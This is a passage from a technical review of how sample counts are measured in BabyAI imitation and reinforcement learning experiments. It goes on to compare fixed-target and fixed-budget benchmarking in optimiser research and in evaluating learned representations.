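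Starting from a language model is a much larger form of pretraining. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) describes an agent that starts with a pretrained language model's weights and receives BabyAI's grid as text. After 10,000 demonstrations per level, it succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of 500 test episodes on GoToRedBall, GoToLocal, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal. The 2019 counts for these levels range from 50,000 to 323,000.

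Most of that difference must come from something in the training or testing other than the language model. In the same study, the original BabyAI agent also reached at least 99.8% on three of the four levels with 10,000 demonstrations, and 97.7% on PutNextLocal. Hui and colleagues' ten agents of the original design averaged only 79.9% on GoToLocal with the same number of demonstrations.

A test in VirtualHome, a simulated household, isolates the effect of pretraining better. On combinations of goals that were missing from the demonstrations, the pretrained agent succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the same network trained from scratch. On familiar kinds of goals, the network trained from scratch did slightly better. Pretraining on text therefore helped with combinations the demonstrations didn't cover, but a count of demonstrations doesn't include that text.

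### Learning from a trained agent

In another experiment, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues replaced the bot with agents trained on the task by reinforcement learning. According to *Scripts*, they trained these agents for about 24 hours, recorded a million demonstrations from them and ran the usual procedure. On GoToRedBallGrey, the new learner needed 1,500–2,100 demonstrations, about a sixth of the 8,400–12,400 it needed from the bot.

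The bot and the expert network both solve the level, but the counts measured with them as teachers differ by a factor of six. A plausible reason is that the expert and the learner were the same kind of neural network. The bot chooses its actions using a stack of subgoals that the learner can't see, and some of its behavior may be hard for a network to reproduce.

The count for the new learner leaves out the expert's practice. Reaching 99% on this level by reinforcement learning takes 15,900–17,400 episodes. Adding these to the demonstrations gives about 17,400–19,500 episodes, more than the number of demonstrations the learner needed from the bot. The real total was probably far higher, since the experts trained for a whole day. Hui and colleagues measured the original agent's training speed at about 1,100 steps per second. At that speed, 24 hours of practice is nearly 100 million steps,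 and this practice reduced the demonstrations needed by about 50,000 steps.

Such a trade can make sense when demonstrations are much harder to get than practice. It would make little sense here, because someone who already has an expert agent can just use it. The experiment shows more about how a teacher's style affects the count than about how to save data.

### Demonstrating only what the agent gets wrong

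The remaining experiment made the teaching interactive. The researchers trained the agent on a small set of demonstrations and then had it attempt new missions. The bot demonstrated missions the agent had failed, and training continued on the enlarged set. This cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 4 on GoToRedBallGrey, and by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on two other levels. An agent learns little from demonstrations of missions it can already complete, and these make up more of a random set as the agent improves.

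The counts include the demonstrations but not the missions the agent attempted to find its failures. If its success rate is p, finding one failure takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is 10 at 90% success, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%. On GoToRedBallGrey, a fourfold cut means roughly 2,500 demonstrations instead of 10,000. If the agent already succeeded 98% of the time when the bot added the last 500 demonstrations, finding those 500 failures would have taken about 25,000 attempts.

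A simulator detects failures automatically, so checking these attempts takes almost no effort, but a human teacher might have to watch them. In this example, the teacher gives 7,500 fewer demonstrations but watches 25,000 attempts, so the method saves effort only if watching an attempt takes less than 0.3 times the effort of giving a demonstration. If the agent could recognise its own failures and ask for help, the teacher would not have to watch most of the attempts.

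In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) count every interaction whose results their agent can use, even if it leads to no improvement. They exclude only separate tests whose results the agent never receives. Under this rule, the attempts in BabyAI's interactive experiment would count.

The unit of measurement can also determine whether interactive teaching looks better than plain imitation. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) starts from an earlier theoretical result that no interactive method can beat plain imitation in general when data is counted in whole demonstrations. That result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with a fourfold reduction in data on a particular BabyAI level.

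Li and Zhang instead count the situations in which the teacher provides the right action. The learner acts on its own, and the teacher gives the correct action for one randomly chosen situation the learner encountered. Let C be the effort one such answer takes relative to one step of an ordinary demonstration. Let R be the highest possible total reward in an episode, and μ the most reward the learner can lose through a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. Their guarantee is better than the one for plain imitation when C is much smaller than R/μ. If an episode is worth up to 100 points and one mistake loses at most 5, then R/μ is 20, and an answer can take several times as much effort as an ordinary step and still be worthwhile. If a single mistake can lose the learner all the reward, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

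One method, tested on four simulated robot-control tasks, matched or beat plain imitation on several of them with half as many labelled situations. Many mistakes in BabyAI are easy to correct, since an agent that turns the wrong way can turn back. Advice on single actions, which the bot can give, might therefore save more of a teacher's time than full demonstrations of missions the agent failed.

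A count of demonstrations also leaves out any work teachers do in commenting on them. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) used a modified BabyAI with about 12,000 demonstrations per task, and compared error-free demonstrations with a mixture in which about two thirds contained random mistakes followed by corrections. A program added written comments or numerical rewards when the agent completed part of a task or handled the wrong object. On missions with new combinations of colour and shape, success was 16.9% with error-free demonstrations, 15.1% with the mixture alone, 68.0% with comments and 69.6% with rewards. With comments and only a quarter of the data, success was 50.7%.

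The learner with comments did about three times as well with a quarter of the demonstrations, but that count leaves out the feedback. McCallum and colleagues point out that in many real settings people would probably have to provide this feedback, and that comments could cost more than numerical scores. The learner also received feedback during the tests. Without it, the performance of agents trained only on comments collapsed, so a teacher would have to keep commenting after training ended. Agents that used both comments and rewards, and had learned to predict the comments, kept 70–80% of their performance without feedback.

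### Three orders of magnitude

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that sample efficiency would have to improve by a factor of at least 1,000 before training with a real human became realistic. We can check this by converting the counts into working time. If a person demonstrated one action per second without breaks, the demonstrations for GoTo would take about 5,900 hours, or three years of full-time work. A thousandfold improvement would cut this to about six hours, which a determined user might accept.

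The improvement needed differs for the other levels. GoToLocal would take about 240 hours, so a thirtyfold improvement would fit it into a working day. GoToRedBallGrey would take 17 hours and needs only a twofold improvement. A million demonstrations of BossLevel would take nearly 12 years, and the agent would still fail 23% of the time. "At least three orders of magnitude" is a reasonable summary for GoTo, but it understates the improvement needed for BossLevel and overstates it for the single-room levels.

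The conclusion applied to the learning methods of 2019, which started from random weights (or from a network trained on another BabyAI level) and had to learn the meaning of every word from demonstrations or rewards. In 2020, Hui and colleagues improved on these methods by making small changes to the network and giving it a learned representation of each object type and colour. The updated agent averaged 99.3% on GoToRedBall after 5,000 demonstrations, while the original design averaged 89.6% and needed between 10,000 and 50,000 to pass 99%.

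The gains were uneven, and none reached a factor of a thousand. On PickupLoc, both the original and the updated agent passed 99% somewhere between 100,000 and 500,000 demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the network changes cut the episodes needed for PutNextLocal from 2.98 million to 1.01 million but made no difference on GoToRedBallGrey.

Agents built on large language models have since done much better. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) reports tests on only one of the five BabyAI tasks in BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games. On the other four, a plain agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions already did too well for any improvement to be measured. The agents receive their observations as text, so they don't need to learn how the grid is encoded. Zhang and colleagues included BabyAI, with different numbers of demonstrations, among their benchmarks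 for coding agents that can read an environment's source code. Across the benchmarks, the programs these agents wrote matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. Both kinds of agent already know about words and objects from pretraining, whereas the 2019 agent had to learn about them from BabyAI itself.

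## The cost of BabyAI's protocol and what replaced it

Demonstrations take almost no effort to produce in BabyAI's simulator, so the main demand is for computation. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues ran 20 to 50 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, which comes to 280 to 700 GPU-days. The preliminary work at least doubles that, to 560 to 1,400 GPU-days, or between one and a half and four years on a single GPU.

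### Why the cost multiplies

Finding a sample count in imitation learning by brute force requires training an agent for every combination of dataset size, seed, level, teaching method and training settings. With 16 dataset sizes, ten seeds and six levels, that is 960 runs for one method. Trying five learning rates, which set how far each update moves the network's weights, raises the total to 4,800.

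BabyAI's estimator needs only 19 runs per level, three initial runs and one at each of the 16 dataset sizes. The initial runs each take about the normal training time T, but the other 16 each take 2T however small the dataset, so a run on 4,000 demonstrations takes as much computation as a run on 32,000. One estimate takes about 35T in total.

The 2019 study made 14 such estimates: six for ordinary imitation, five with pretraining and three with a trained agent as the teacher. At 19 runs each, these would take 266 runs. Reinforcement learning added 60, and the baselines on all 19 levels added 19. In the interactive experiment, the researchers trained an agent from scratch every time they enlarged the dataset by 19%, and they repeated this three times on three levels, which comes to about 165 runs. The total is roughly 500 runs, excluding the preliminary work.

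Research on learning from less data still takes a lot of computation. The experiments for *SEAR* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method tested on simulated robot tasks, took 12,076 GPU-hours, or about 500 GPU-days, not counting development and debugging. A GPU-day now provides far more computation than it did in 2018. Simulation has also become much faster. *NAVIX* (2024) is a version of MiniGrid that runs on GPUs. It can train thousands of agents at once and finish a week's experiment in 15 minutes. This mainly helps reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to act to get its data. In imitation learning, most of the computation goes into fitting the network to recorded demonstrations, so a faster simulator mainly speeds up testing.

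### Five dataset sizes instead of an interval

Hui and colleagues replaced the compute-intensive Gaussian-process estimate with the approach of Żołna and colleagues, who had reported success rates after training on 1/64, 1/8 and all of a million demonstrations. For most levels, Hui and colleagues used 5,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 500,000 demonstrations, with ten seeds at each size.

This takes 50 runs per level, more than the 19 in the earlier example. In return, it gives an average and a standard deviation at every size without assuming a shape for the curve. The experimenter also knows the number of runs in advance. The sample count must lie between the largest size at which average success is below 99% and the next size up.

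| Level | Original agent, from the grid | Original agent, interpolated | Original agent, 2019 interval | Updated agent, from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | under 5 | – | 8.4–12.4 | under 5 |
| GoToRedBall | 10–50 | 42 | 50–62 | under 5 |
| GoToLocal | 100–500 | 211 | 149–193 | 10–50 |
| PickupLoc | 100–500 | 284 | 204–241 | 100–500 |
| PutNextLocal | 100–500 | 384 | 245–323 | 50–100 |
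| GoTo | over 100 | – | 341–409 | 10–100 |

All figures are in thousands of demonstrations. The 2019 intervals for GoToLocal, PickupLoc and PutNextLocal fall inside the grid's brackets. The interval for GoToRedBall starts at 49,670 and barely overlaps its bracket, because ten agents trained on 50,000 demonstrations averaged 99.2%, with a standard error of 0.06 points. The 2019 procedure therefore probably overestimated this count too, though by much less than for GoToRedBallGrey.

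Interpolation narrows a bracket of 100,000 to 500,000 demonstrations to a single estimate. On GoToLocal, the original agent's failure rate was 2.2% with 100,000 demonstrations and 0.4% with 500,000. A power law through these two points crosses 1% at 211,000 demonstrations. The four interpolated counts in the table are all within about 35% of the middle of the 2019 interval. Interpolation also shows improvements that the brackets are too wide to show. Both versions of the agent have the same bracket on PickupLoc, but the updated agent's interpolated count is about 132,000, less than half the original's 284,000.

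Hui and colleagues returned to fixed-budget measurement for the full set of 19 levels, training one agent per level on a million demonstrations. The updated agent solved 15 levels, compared with 11 for the original. They wrote that performance improved on all levels, but on GoToImpUnlock it fell from 87.2% to 84.0%. With one run each and 512 test episodes, the drop could easily be due to chance.

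### Repeating the reinforcement-learning counts

Two groups reran the original agent with reinforcement learning. Loynd, Fernandez and colleagues used the released code with its default settings in *Working Memory Graphs* (2019) and reported the median of ten runs on each level. Hui and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of ten runs, from which we can calculate a 99% interval. For ten runs, this interval extends 3.25 standard errors either side of the mean. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by √10, so the interval is the mean plus or minus 1.03 standard deviations.

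| Level | 2019 interval | Loynd and colleagues, median | Hui and colleagues, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 15.9–17.4 | 16 | 15.9–26.1 |
| GoToRedBall | 261–334 | 283 | 245–301 |
| GoToLocal | 903–1,114 | 1,064 | 1,053–1,569 |
| PickupLoc | 1,447–1,643 | 1,557 | 1,499–2,095 |
| PutNextLocal | 2,186–2,727 | – | 2,807–3,161 |
| GoTo | 816–1,964 | – | 1,125–2,077 |

These figures are in thousands of episodes. All four of Loynd and colleagues' medians fall within the 2019 intervals, so the published code reproduces the published counts. Hui and colleagues' intervals overlap the 2019 ones on five levels but not on PutNextLocal, where their mean is 21% higher.

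Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of agreement. The two intervals for GoToLocal overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference between the means is significant at the 1% level. Two of the six counts therefore changed by more than chance would explain. Because Loynd and colleagues matched the 2019 figure for GoToLocal, the most likely cause is a change in the code or settings between 2019 and 2020. Anyone who compares a new agent with a published count should rerun the old agent, since an apparent improvement of 20% could come from the same kind of change.

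Another set of runs differed more from Loynd and colleagues' results. In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) trained a baseline with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and counted individual steps. The baseline needed 3.5 million steps on GoToRedBall and 13.8 million on GoToLocal, close to the 3.7 million and 16.4 million that Loynd and colleagues measured. On PickupLoc it needed 9.5 million, compared with their 25.6 million. Different settings could explain the discrepancy.

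### Training settings

Hui and colleagues also tried an agent that receives a small image of its surroundings instead of a list of codes. They marked this agent "Not Trainable" on PutNextLocal and GoTo at the usual learning rate. At half that rate, it solved PutNextLocal after an average of 1.30 million episodes and GoTo after 845,000. An experimenter who had tried only the usual rate would have had no sample count for these levels, and might have concluded that the image input caused the failure.

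The lower rate did not help every agent. Halving the rate raised the number of episodes needed on PickupLoc from 710,000 to 1.73 million for the agent that kept the original codes but had the improved network. This agent needed fewer episodes than the image agent at the higher rate and more at the lower one, although the runs varied so much that the reversal may be due to chance. A sample count therefore depends on both the agent and its settings, and a comparison is fair only if both agents get the same amount of tuning.

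Loynd and colleagues show how much tuning can matter. Their agent, which receives a list of the objects in view, needed far less data than the BabyAI baseline. On PickupLoc it reached 99% success after a median of 222,000 steps, about 115 times fewer than the baseline's 25.6 million. This is one of the most precise counts on any BabyAI level, because they used 100 runs and tested success on 10,000 new episodes. They warn that the results are not directly comparable, partly because they tuned the settings separately for each level, while the baseline used one configuration throughout, and partly because their agent received the instruction already split into its parts.

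When they applied the settings tuned on GoToLocal to the other levels, the count rose from 1,600 to 5,000 steps on GoToObj, from 6,700 to 13,500 on GoToRedBallGrey and from 16,000 to 34,700 on GoToRedBall. On PickupLoc, the agent no longer reached 99% within a million steps. Tuning to each level cut the count by a factor of two or three on the easy levels and by more than four on PickupLoc.

The count also leaves out the steps used for tuning. Loynd and colleagues ran five searches for each combination of agent and level, and each search trained many agents with different settings. On PickupLoc, a search with 115 training runs of 222,000 steps each would use as much experience as the baseline needed to learn the level. In a simulator, the extra steps only take more computation, but if every step involved a person or a robot, the tuning would cancel the reduction in training data.

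### Slow runs and the number of seeds

The updated agent needed a mean of 611,000 episodes on GoToLocal, with a standard deviation of 760,000. The usual 99% interval would run from −170,000 to 1.39 million, but an episode count can't be negative. The calculation fails because it assumes that the average of ten runs is roughly normally distributed, and one very slow run is enough to break that assumption.

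Because this agent's results vary so much, an experimenter would also need about a thousand runs to find the mean within 10% at 99% confidence. About ten runs would be enough for the version that received the original codes, which averaged 437,000 episodes with a standard deviation of 45,000. A median would be much less sensitive to a single slow run, but it would not show the risk of one, which matters to someone who can train only once. Reporting all ten counts would let readers see both the typical result and that risk.

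The slow runs partly depend on the settings. At half the learning rate, the updated agent averaged 449,000 episodes on the same level, with a standard deviation of 176,000.

### Extrapolating from small datasets

Training on a few small datasets and extrapolating to a 99% success rate would save data and computation, but the estimate can be far too high. In Hui and colleagues' results on GoToLocal, the original agent's failure rate was 27.5% after 5,000 demonstrations and 20.1% after 10,000. If the failure rate follows a power law, a·n^(−β), then β = log₂(27.5/20.1) ≈ 0.452. Reducing it from 20.1% to 1% would then take 20.1^(1/0.452) ≈ 760 times as much data, or 7.6 million demonstrations. Based on the 2019 runs, the agent needs 149,000 to 193,000, so the prediction is about 45 times too high.

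Chance variation between seeds is not the main problem. Moving both points by one standard error in opposite directions changes the prediction to about 4 million or 16 million, which is still at least 20 times too high. The same calculation does worse on levels where the agent has further to go:

| Level | Failure rate at 10,000 demonstrations | Prediction from 5,000 and 10,000 | 2019 interval | Overestimate |
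|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 6.9% | 260,000 | 50,000–62,000 | about 5 times |
| GoToLocal | 20.1% | 7.6 million | 149,000–193,000 | about 45 times |
| PickupLoc | 34.7% | 33 million | 204,000–241,000 | about 150 times |
| PutNextLocal | 60.9% | 1.2 billion | 245,000–323,000 | about 4,000 times |

The predictions improve quickly as the data gets closer to the target. For GoToLocal, a power law through the results at 10,000 and 50,000 demonstrations gives a prediction of 278,000 demonstrations, and a power law through the results at 50,000 and 100,000 gives 205,000.

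Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found the same pattern in image recognition. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, but their networks' error followed a curve at first and became straight only with more data. A line fitted to the early part is too shallow, so it overestimates the data needed to reach the target, in one example by a factor of 12.

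To correct this, they fit a quadratic curve up to some dataset size and a straight line beyond it. A few early results can't show where the curve will straighten, so they predict that point with a second model trained on learning curves from other datasets. This reduced the overestimate in their example from 12 times to 1.9 times. Adding data in two steps, with the first limited to the range where the prediction was reliable, reduced it to 1.2 times. Applying the method to BabyAI would require a collection of learning curves from similar tasks.

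Extrapolation can also underestimate the data needed. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, fitted four kinds of curve to results from image tasks. Each kind almost always erred in the same direction, and the power law was among those that predicted too little data. Their version of the power law has an extra constant, which lets it level off at any accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the images needed for 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000, because the learning curve is nearly flat there. Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each.

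Any such method assumes that more data helps. In *LCDB 1.1*, about 14% of learning curves significantly violated the usual assumptions that performance improves with more data and that the gains gradually shrink. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple neural network. Standard formulas fitted the violating curves much less well. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), SmolVLA, a small pretrained robot model, was tested on a real robot arm. Out of 40 attempts, it succeeded in 4 after 25 demonstrations, 21 after 50, 14 after 100 and 15 after 200. Extrapolating from the first two results would have wrongly predicted near-perfect performance soon after 50 demonstrations.

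Some tasks do suit extrapolation. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), failure rates on three simulated robot tasks closely followed a power law. The target success rates included 50%, 70% and 90%, so the results don't establish that the power law holds up to 99%.

### Lowering the target

Accepting a lower success rate also saves computation. Srinivasan and colleagues set a target of 95% for BabyAI's larger levels because even their baseline had difficulty reaching 99%. Their own method starts the agent one step from the goal, in positions taken from the bot's demonstrations, and moves the starting point back as the agent improves.

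For PutNextLocal, they reported how many steps the agent needed to reach three success rates, with starting positions taken from 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations. Averaged over the four settings, the agent took 33 million steps to reach 90%, 43 million to reach 95% and 61 million to reach 99%. A target of 95% instead of 99% would have saved about 30% of the steps, and between 22% and 40% in the individual settings.

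On the same level, lowering the target from 99% to 95% reduces the data needed by much more in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning. Interpolation between Hui and colleagues' results gives about 116,000 demonstrations for the original agent to reach 95% and 384,000 to reach 99%, so the lower target takes 70% fewer. Part of the difference may come from the unit, since a reinforcement-learning agent usually finishes its missions in fewer steps as it improves. The lower target also shortens testing, because the number of consecutive successes needed to confirm the rate falls from 299 to 59.

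The lower target loses information about the harder levels. By a 95% standard, the original and updated agents would each have solved 16 levels with a million demonstrations, instead of 11 and 15, so the comparison would not have shown the improvement. A 5% failure rate also matters more when an agent must complete several tasks in a row. If each attempt is independent, an agent with a 95% success rate completes ten in a row about 60% of the time, and one with a 99% success rate does so about 90% of the time.

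### A thousand demonstrations per level

The standard public data for BabyAI now comes in a fixed size. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 338 reinforcement learning datasets, 170 of which contain BabyAI demonstrations by the bot. Each of the 170 has 1,000 episodes. Every level comes in two versions, one with the agent's limited view and one with the whole grid visible.

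A thousand demonstrations is fewer than any of the 2019 counts for learning from the bot, which started at 8,400. The datasets therefore suit fixed-budget comparisons and agents that start with a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues replayed the recorded actions to convert the full views into limited ones, then combined the two versions to get 2,000 demonstrations per task. For GoToLocal, this gave 10,809 steps, about one eightieth of what the 2019 agent needed. They also tested budgets of 0, 64 and 256 demonstrations.

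Training an agent from random weights on far fewer episodes than its sample count may reveal very little. McCallum and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning baseline on at most 36,000 episodes of BabyAI tasks similar to PickupLoc and PutNextLocal, for which the 2019 sample counts were 1.4 to 2.7 million. On missions with new combinations of features, the baseline did slightly worse than an agent acting at random. Such a result doesn't show whether an agent needs a million episodes or would never learn the task.

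Researchers who want to measure a sample count can still generate more data, because Younis and colleagues published the scripts that produced the datasets. Each dataset also records the version of the environment, the random seeds and the software packages it requires. Similar records for the 2019 and 2020 experiments would make it easier to find out why the counts for PutNextLocal differ.

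## Fixing the target or fixing the data: optimisers and learned representations

BabyAI's users moved from a fixed target to fixed amounts of data mainly because the fixed target took more computation. Two other fields have debated the same choice on its merits. One benchmarks numerical optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a function. The other compares learned representations, the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent an image or a sentence.

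### Why COCO counts evaluations

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform for testing numerical optimisers. An optimiser can learn about the function it is minimising only by submitting a point and receiving the function's value there, which counts as one evaluation. The platform records how many evaluations the optimiser uses before the value first falls to a target. The paper calls this number the runtime and uses no other measure of performance. Since evaluations are the optimiser's only data, the runtime is a sample count.

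In a companion paper on measuring performance, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue that fixed targets are better than fixed budgets because the results can be interpreted. If optimiser A reaches the target in 1,000 evaluations and optimiser B in 7,000, A is seven times faster. If both instead get 1,000 evaluations and A finishes with half of B's error, we can't tell how much better A is without knowing how hard it is to halve the error. B might need ten more evaluations to catch up on one function and a million on another.

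The size of the error also depends on an arbitrary scale. If A's error is half of B's on a function whose lowest value is zero, squaring all the function's values makes it a quarter. Many optimisers only check which of two points has the lower value, so they would still visit the same points, and their runtimes would not change as long as the experimenter squared the target too.

Hansen and colleagues also want a measure whose typical values span a wide range, not one that stays between 0.98 and 1.0. Success rates near the top of a BabyAI learning curve fall in a similarly narrow band, while the numbers of demonstrations behind them can differ severalfold.

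Theorists who study evolutionary algorithms, which search by random variation and selection, have a more practical reason to prefer targets. In *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis*, Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2021) found that a proof of how long an algorithm takes to find the best solution often also gives the time to reach any lesser target, with little extra work. They did not find results for fixed budgets more informative or easier to interpret, and such results tend to be harder to prove. They see a use for budgets in designing a program that switches methods after a set time, while targets suit one that switches at a set solution quality.

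### Runs that miss the target

A run that stops before reaching the target has no runtime, only a lower bound. Hansen and colleagues fill the gap by simulating restarts. Someone whose optimiser got stuck would normally start it again from a new random point, and repeat this until an attempt succeeded. The cost of reaching the target is then the total number of evaluations over all the attempts. To simulate this, they draw one of the recorded runs at random, put it back, and keep drawing until they draw a successful run, adding up the evaluations along the way. The average over many such simulations has a simple formula:

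average runtime = evaluations spent in all runs ÷ number of successful runs.

For a successful run, only the evaluations up to the target count.

Suppose an optimiser is run three times. One run reaches the target after 2,000 evaluations, and the other two stop without reaching it after 10,000 each. The average runtime is the total number of evaluations divided by the number of successes, (2,000 + 10,000 + 10,000) ÷ 1 = 22,000. This is the expected number of evaluations if the optimiser is restarted until it succeeds. With a success probability p of 1/3, the expected number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p = 2. Two failures use 20,000 evaluations, and the success uses another 2,000. Many users would need fewer evaluations than this average, since a third of them would succeed on the first attempt, and the median is 12,000 evaluations.

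Other ways of summarising the same three runs give very different numbers. Averaging only the successful runs gives 2,000, which would favour an optimiser that rarely works but is quick when it does. Treating each failed run as if it had reached the target when it stopped gives 7,333. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice, calls the average runtime the gold standard for continuous problems. It also describes a convention from route planning and logic problems, in which each failed run counts as two or ten times the maximum budget. With a budget of 10,000, that gives 14,000 or 67,333.

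The average runtime depends heavily on when unsuccessful runs stop. If the two failures had stopped after 3,000 evaluations, the average would have been 8,000, and if they had continued to 100,000, it would have been 202,000. Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016), who wrote the platform's experimental procedure, treat the stopping rule as part of the optimiser, because stopping a hopeless run early saves evaluations. In their experience, standard numerical software often stops too early and evolutionary software too late.

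That defence fails when the experimenter imposes the limit. A run cut off at 10,000 evaluations might have succeeded at 11,000, so the simulated restart would be wasteful. Hansen and colleagues warn that the estimate is then likely to be too pessimistic if fewer than half the runs succeed. The estimate is also unreliable when only a few runs succeed. Even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none at the 5% level, and the average runtime is undefined if no run succeeds.

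The formula is still in use. *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory legs* (2026) uses it to combine 128 runs of a program that plans spacecraft routes, counting all the computation used by failed runs.

It would also suit reinforcement learning, where each new training run has to collect its own episodes. In imitation learning, a second run can reuse the first run's demonstrations, so a failed run wastes computation but none of the teacher's time. Adding up the demonstrations over restarts would count them twice.

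### Many targets instead of one

COCO uses a series of targets for each test function rather than a single one. The targets sit at decreasing distances above the function's known lowest value. One example uses 51 distances from 100 down to 10⁻⁸, each about 1.6 times smaller than the one before. A single run gives a runtime for every target it reaches. Hansen and colleagues then plot the share of targets reached against the number of evaluations, often combining many functions in one plot. The plot shows whether an optimiser makes fast early progress but is slow to refine its answer.

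For problems where only a few evaluations are feasible, Hansen and colleagues derive the targets from budgets. They might choose a budget of ten evaluations per dimension and find the easiest target that a reference optimiser needs, on average, more than this budget to reach. Any optimiser that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. They prefer this to setting targets by hand because it is easier to judge what number of evaluations is reasonable than what function value is. However, the targets then depend on the choice of reference optimiser.

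### Optimisers that train neural networks

The argument for targets carried over to optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an optimiser takes to train a network to a set level of performance on examples it wasn't trained on. To motivate the benchmark, the paper shows two training runs of an image classifier that finished with error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their error curves cross several times, even when each curve plots only the best result so far, so which run is faster depends on the target. The paper acknowledges that any target is somewhat arbitrary and concludes that everyone should therefore use the same targets.

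Standard targets make results comparable, but the ranking can still depend on which targets are chosen. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 13 entries on nine tasks, including translation and speech recognition. Each entry had to use the same settings on every task, except for the number of examples it processed at once. An entry that missed a target counted as infinitely slow on that task. The winner, a version of the Schedule-Free AdamW optimiser, reached the target on only six of the nine tasks.

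Another optimiser, Muon, came sixth. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon came first, because it had narrowly missed several of the original targets and received no credit for coming close. The scores changed less than the ranks. Relaxing all the targets by the same percentage also affects tasks unequally. With targets 10% easier, a baseline optimiser needed 5% of its original time to reach the target for predicting clicks on advertisements, but 75% for language modelling.

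*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) states that time to target is useful only if enough of the algorithms reach the target, and these results also illustrate that condition. If most of the algorithms miss the target, the benchmark mainly measures which ones reach it at all.

AlgoPerf ranks entries by time on fixed hardware, but Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compare optimisers by data. They first fix the data, training a language model with each optimiser on a set number of tokens and recording its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They then use that loss as a fixed target and calculate, from a learning curve fitted for the standard optimiser, AdamW, how many tokens AdamW would need to reach it. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to match a new optimiser trained on 10 billion,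 the new optimiser's speedup is 1.3. Every optimiser gets a score, which is a ratio of amounts of data. The method requires a reliable learning curve for AdamW, so Wen and colleagues had to train it on several amounts of data.

Earlier papers had reported that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly and found that the new optimisers were at most 1.4 times faster, and only about 1.1 times faster for the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the reported advantage had come from weak baselines, since changing one setting could make training with a popular AdamW recipe twice as fast.

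The best optimiser also depended on the amount of data. Muon did best when the models trained on one to four times the standard amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. At eight times the standard amount, Soap and Kron did better.

Wen and colleagues warn against taking such results from an unfinished run, and compare only finished runs, each planned for its own amount of data. Optimisers usually make smaller and smaller updates towards the planned end of training, and the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times during this phase.

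### Five measures on one curve

A network trained on one task often produces representations that help with another. To use such a representation, an experimenter trains a small network, called a probe, to predict labels from it instead of from the raw data. If the representation is good, the probe should need few labelled examples. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual ways of scoring a representation and two new ones all correspond to parts of the same learning curve.

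The curve plots the probe's expected loss L(n) on new cases against the number n of labelled examples. The loss on one case is −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label, so the loss is zero when p = 1. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

| Measure | Formula | Part of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (or accuracy) | L(n) | Height at a chosen n |
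| Mutual information | Limit of L(n) as n grows | Height with unlimited data |
| Minimum description length | L(1) + … + L(n) | Area under the curve up to n |
| ε sample complexity | Smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε | Amount of data where the curve reaches height ε |
| Surplus description length | Sum of L(n) − ε wherever this is positive | Area between the curve and a line at height ε |

Description length, a measure from data compression, is the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. After each label, both sides retrain identical probes, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next label. A label takes fewer bits the more probability the probe gave it, so a representation that makes learning fast gives a short message.

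Mutual information measures how much information a representation contains about the labels, however hard that information is to extract. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plan it describes, even if nobody can break the code. Processing the data can never add information about the labels, so by this measure no representation is better than the raw data. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a probe will need.

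Whitney and colleagues' two measures both set a tolerated loss ε as the target. The ε sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach that loss, rather than a given success rate. It describes one learning method on one task, whereas sample complexity in learning theory describes the worst case. Surplus description length also accounts for how high the probe's loss is before it reaches the target.

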